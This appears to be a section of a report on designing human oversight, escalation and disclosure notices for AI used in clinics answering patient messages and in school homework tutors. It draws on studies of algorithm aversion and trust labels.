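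Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They asked 280 people to predict how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. About 51% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions, and 74% when they could change them by up to 50 bikes. They also showed some participants charts of how the model used the weather and time of day. Of those who saw the charts, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explaining an AI may therefore increase acceptance less than letting people correct it, although participants saw the charts only once and a wrong bike forecast harms nobody.

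In these experiments, the people who used the predictions could also adjust them, so the results apply most directly to doctors and teachers. A patient can't sensibly adjust her own diagnosis by 10%. She could correct the facts the AI has about her, ask for a person or refuse the service, but the experiments don't show whether these kinds of control have the same effect.

### Telling people who checked a message

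Evidence is mixed on whether patients trust an AI's message more when they know a nurse checked it. People with Parkinson's disease told Alves and colleagues that human review reassured them and added accountability, but experiments with labels are less encouraging.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice that researchers had labelled as coming from a human, an AI or both. The 1,050 participants in the first of two studies found the advice more empathetic and reliable when it had the human label. They rated advice with the combined label no better than advice with the AI label. The differences were small (less than 0.3 standard deviations), but the second study found the same pattern. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes research by Rubin and colleagues in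 which 6,282 participants found identical AI-written replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. Those replies offered emotional support, so people may react differently to medical advice.

Mentioning AI can also affect how patients see the doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor whose use of AI varied.

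| What participants learned | Trustworthiness | Willingness to book an appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 3.88 | 3.61 |
| The doctor uses AI for administration | 3.66 | 3.32 |
| The doctor uses AI for diagnosis | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| The doctor uses AI for treatment | 3.61 | 3.15 |

Even AI for paperwork made people less willing to book, and the three uses of AI did not differ significantly from one another.

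Readers can learn little about review from these labels and descriptions. "Human and AI" could mean that a doctor corrected a draft or that she pasted a chatbot's answer into an email. None of these experiments tested a notice such as "a nurse read your record and corrected this draft", and there is little comparable evidence from schools. A clinic therefore can't assume that a notice about review will restore the trust it loses by mentioning AI.

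That gives clinics a reason to leave the AI out of the notice, especially if a nurse approved the message. But patients would then believe the nurse had written it, and some would feel deceived if they found out. The better reason for a notice is that it helps patients decide how much to rely on a message and whom to ask about it. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about summaries of clinical trials, also recommends clear disclosure, along with meaningful review. Patients in the survey trusted AI least when no person was involved.

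### What to decide for each task

A task needs prior approval if a wrong output could do serious harm before anyone corrected it and the user probably wouldn't notice the mistake. The reviewer must also be able to improve on the AI, since review can add more errors than it removes. If waiting is dangerous, the system should give fixed instructions at once and call a person.

Escalation rules work best if they depend on something easy to recognise, such as a new symptom or a pupil's fourth failed attempt. Low confidence reported by the AI is a useful extra trigger, but the AI can be wrong even when it reports high confidence. Each rule also needs a named person on duty and a deadline, or the case may be left waiting in a queue.

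Users should be able to ask for a person at any point in a conversation. That person needs to see the case and have the authority to change the result. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* notes that the European right to human intervention comes without guidance on how to judge the quality of the review. A clinic could therefore meet the formal requirement by having a receptionist read the AI's answer to the patient.

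Opting out of the AI is different from opting out of monitoring. A patient can refuse AI-drafted replies and still use the clinic, as long as the alternative isn't a three-week wait. A school may reasonably refuse to let a pupil use its AI tutor without the software that monitors for signs of danger.

A notice should state who reads what and when, for example, "A nurse reads some chats each Friday, but nobody checks an answer before you get it."

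### Writing the arrangement down

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting such decisions. An organisation first describes the task, the AI, the people who use it and the setting. It then describes who oversees the AI, with what authority and tools, and how the oversight could fail. Finally, it sets out how overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide what to do and intervene.

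The medical example is an AI that looks for bleeding and other urgent problems in CT scans of the head. It highlights suspicious areas, gives a probability and moves urgent scans up the radiologist's list. The template divides oversight into three layers.

| Layer | Who oversees | Authority | Tools | How it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | Override the AI, correct the report, call for urgent care | Highlighted areas and confidence scores | Automation bias, too many false alarms, misleading highlights, lack of time |
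| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Restrict or suspend the AI, require retraining | Logs, dashboards and replays of past cases | Incomplete logs, averages that hide serious errors, nobody taking responsibility |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies | Require changes, restrict use, withdraw certification | Audit trails and reports of harm | Late reports, rules with too little clinical detail |

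In this report's terms, the radiologist gives prior approval to each report, and senior staff carry out after-the-fact review. Suppose the AI starts missing small bleeds after the hospital buys a new scanner. A radiologist may catch one and correct the report but assume it was a one-off. Senior staff who see the same correction in 20 reports can stop using the AI on that scanner.

The template can expose gaps before a system goes into use. When Gaube and colleagues applied it to an AI for hiring, they found that responsibility was split between two overseers, so each might leave a problem to the other. But a completed template only describes a plan. They used four examples to test whether the template was practical and did not test whether it reduced harm. The template also has no heading for what users learn about the oversight, so a clinic or school should add one.

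### A clinic that answers patients' messages

Suppose a clinic is open from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. and uses AI to help answer 200 messages a day. It could divide the work as follows.

| Task | Stake | Oversight | Escalation | Notice to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings and opening hours | Low: a missed appointment | Autonomous; staff read a sample each week | Any mention of a symptom or medicine goes to a nurse | "This is an automatic reply. Nobody checked it before we sent it." |
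| Standard instructions, such as how to prepare for a blood test | Medium: a test the patient has to repeat | Advance limits: the AI can send only text that a nurse has approved; staff read a sample each week | Questions that the text doesn't answer go to a nurse | "A nurse approved this text for general use. Nobody checked whether it fits your case." |
| Advice on symptoms, results or medicines | High: delayed or wrong treatment | Prior approval by a nurse who opens the patient's record | The nurse passes doubtful cases to the duty doctor | "An AI drafted this reply. Nurse Lee read your message and record and approved it." |
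| Possible emergencies | Very high, with no time to wait | A fixed message at once; the duty nurse watches for alerts | The nurse phones within 15 minutes during opening hours | "Call emergency services now. Don't wait for us. Nobody here reads messages after 6 p.m." |

Approving every message could take a nurse more time than the clinic has. If each review took three minutes, 200 messages would take ten hours. If 70 of them asked for medical advice, reviewing only those would take three and a half hours. Many patients might like the nurse to check booking messages too, but that would leave her less time for the messages where a mistake matters more.

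Sorting messages is the weakest point in this design. A patient might write, "Can I move Thursday's appointment? The chest pain is worse." If the AI treats this as a booking, it may offer her a slot next week and no nurse will see the message. The clinic should make the escalation rule override the category, and staff should look for missed symptoms when they read the weekly sample of booking messages. Staff could also send test messages like this one to see how the AI sorts them.

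The notice about medical advice is true only if Nurse Lee opens the record. The clinic could have the software withhold the approval button until she does, though this wouldn't prove that she had read it. Planting known errors in the drafts, as described earlier, would be a better test of whether she had. One doctor should be in charge of the whole service, with authority to narrow the AI's tasks or switch it off.

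Patients who don't want AI-drafted replies could ask the nurse to write to them herself. The clinic should promise these patients an answer within the same time as other patients, at least for medical questions, and count how many choose this option. If half did, the clinic would save much less time than planned.

### A school's homework tutor

A secondary school could use the same approach for an AI tutor that pupils use at home, but the tutor has to give explanations without waiting for approval, and an adult may see what a child has written.

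| Task | Stake | Oversight | Escalation | Notice to the pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining homework | Low for one reply, higher if it keeps teaching a wrong method | Autonomous within advance limits; teachers read 20 random chats a week without names | After four failed attempts, or if the pupil asks, the class teacher gets a note before the next lesson | "The tutor can be wrong. No teacher checks its answers first. Teachers read a few chats each week without names." |
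| Moving a pupil to easier or harder work | Medium: it can hold a pupil back for months | Prior approval by the class teacher | The pupil or a parent can ask the head of department to look again | "The tutor suggested this level and Ms Khan agreed." |
| Marking work that counts towards a grade | High: it can affect a pupil's future | Prior approval: the teacher marks the work before seeing the AI's mark | A second teacher hears appeals | "Ms Khan read your essay and decided the mark. An AI also suggested one." |
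| Noticing signs of danger | Very high | Software scans every chat; the safeguarding lead reads flagged passages | The lead responds within 30 minutes in school hours; at other times the tutor shows a helpline | "Software checks every chat for signs of danger. Mr Cole reads what it flags, but not at night. If you need help now, call this number." |

The limits on explanations could require the tutor to keep to the syllabus and give no full solution until a pupil has made an attempt. Twenty chats a week is a small sample, with a 64% chance of including a fault that affects 5% of chats. Over ten weeks, the chance of seeing a fault that affects only 1% of chats is 87%. Finding faults this way is slow, but a teacher can usually correct a bad explanation later. One member of staff needs the authority to change the tutor's settings, or the readers' comments may not lead to any changes.

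A teacher who marks an essay before seeing the AI's mark is less likely to copy it, but she saves no marking time. The AI's mark serves as a second opinion, and she rereads the essay if the two marks differ widely. For classwork that doesn't count toward a grade, the school could save her time by letting her see the AI's comments first.

This design gives parents less information than most parents in the American polls wanted. They would see how long their child used the tutor and for which subjects, but not the transcripts, and Mr Cole would decide whether to contact them after an alert. The school could defend this for 15-year-olds, because a pupil whose problem is at home may otherwise tell nobody. For an 11-year-old, the school might reasonably let parents read the chats, as long as the child knows they can.

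Families could also refuse the tutor. Their children would get the same exercises on paper and a weekly session with a teacher, which the school would have to pay for. Without these alternatives, refusing would leave the child with less help.

### Comfort and safety

One objection is that designing oversight around expectations makes people feel safe without making them safer. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were nearly as willing to use a model they could adjust by 2 percentiles as one they could adjust by 10, so a company might win acceptance with a control that does almost nothing.

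Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that giving people control can also make results worse. They gave 292 people in Switzerland the same task, predicting maths results. Participants chose whether to get recommendations from the statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the recommendation, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, the share choosing the model rose by 7 points and they felt more confident, but their average error grew from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. They were less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors (60%) than those with smaller errors (64%). Participants were mostly students and had no more information than the model, so a doctor who can examine the patient might do better.

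The usual reply is that a safe system helps nobody if people won't use it. Whether that justifies giving people control depends on what they would do otherwise. Let *r*₀ be the share who use the AI without control and *r*₁ the share who use it with control. Let *m* be the AI's average error, *o* the error of people who do without it, and *δ* the error that their adjustments add. Control reduces the overall average error if:

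(*r*₁ − *r*₀)(*o* − *m*) > *r*₁*δ*

In Dietvorst and colleagues' second study, letting people adjust the model's output raised its use from 47% to 70%. In their third, people who relied on themselves were off by 24.5 percentiles and those who used the model unchanged by 18.2. By these figures, allowing adjustments lowers the average error as long as they add less than about 2.1 percentiles to the model's error. Sele and Chugunova measured an increase of 0.6, which would bring the average error down from about 21.5 to 20.5. In their own experiment, however, people who turned down the model got equally accurate recommendations from a person, so wider use of the model couldn't improve accuracy, and the adjustments reduced it.

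These figures come from several groups of people and concern maths scores, so they only illustrate the reasoning. That reasoning suggests the reply is strong for a patient who would otherwise go without advice, but weak for one who could easily see a good doctor. The reply doesn't help a hospital that uses AI on every patient regardless of their wishes, because control can't increase use there.

The reply also doesn't justify encouraging more trust than a system deserves. Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Authors' Reply* when discussing an AI that adapts its explanations to the user's emotions. A warmer tone may help people accept good advice but can also make bad advice harder to question. A notice with a nurse's name and photograph could have the same effect if she rarely corrects anything.

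A clinic or school should therefore measure safety and acceptance separately. It can count the errors reviewers catch and the harm that still occurs, and ask users who they think is checking. The school should have a safeguarding lead for the homework tutor even if parents would accept the tutor without one. If patients want a nurse to approve booking messages, the clinic can explain why she doesn't and let them phone instead.
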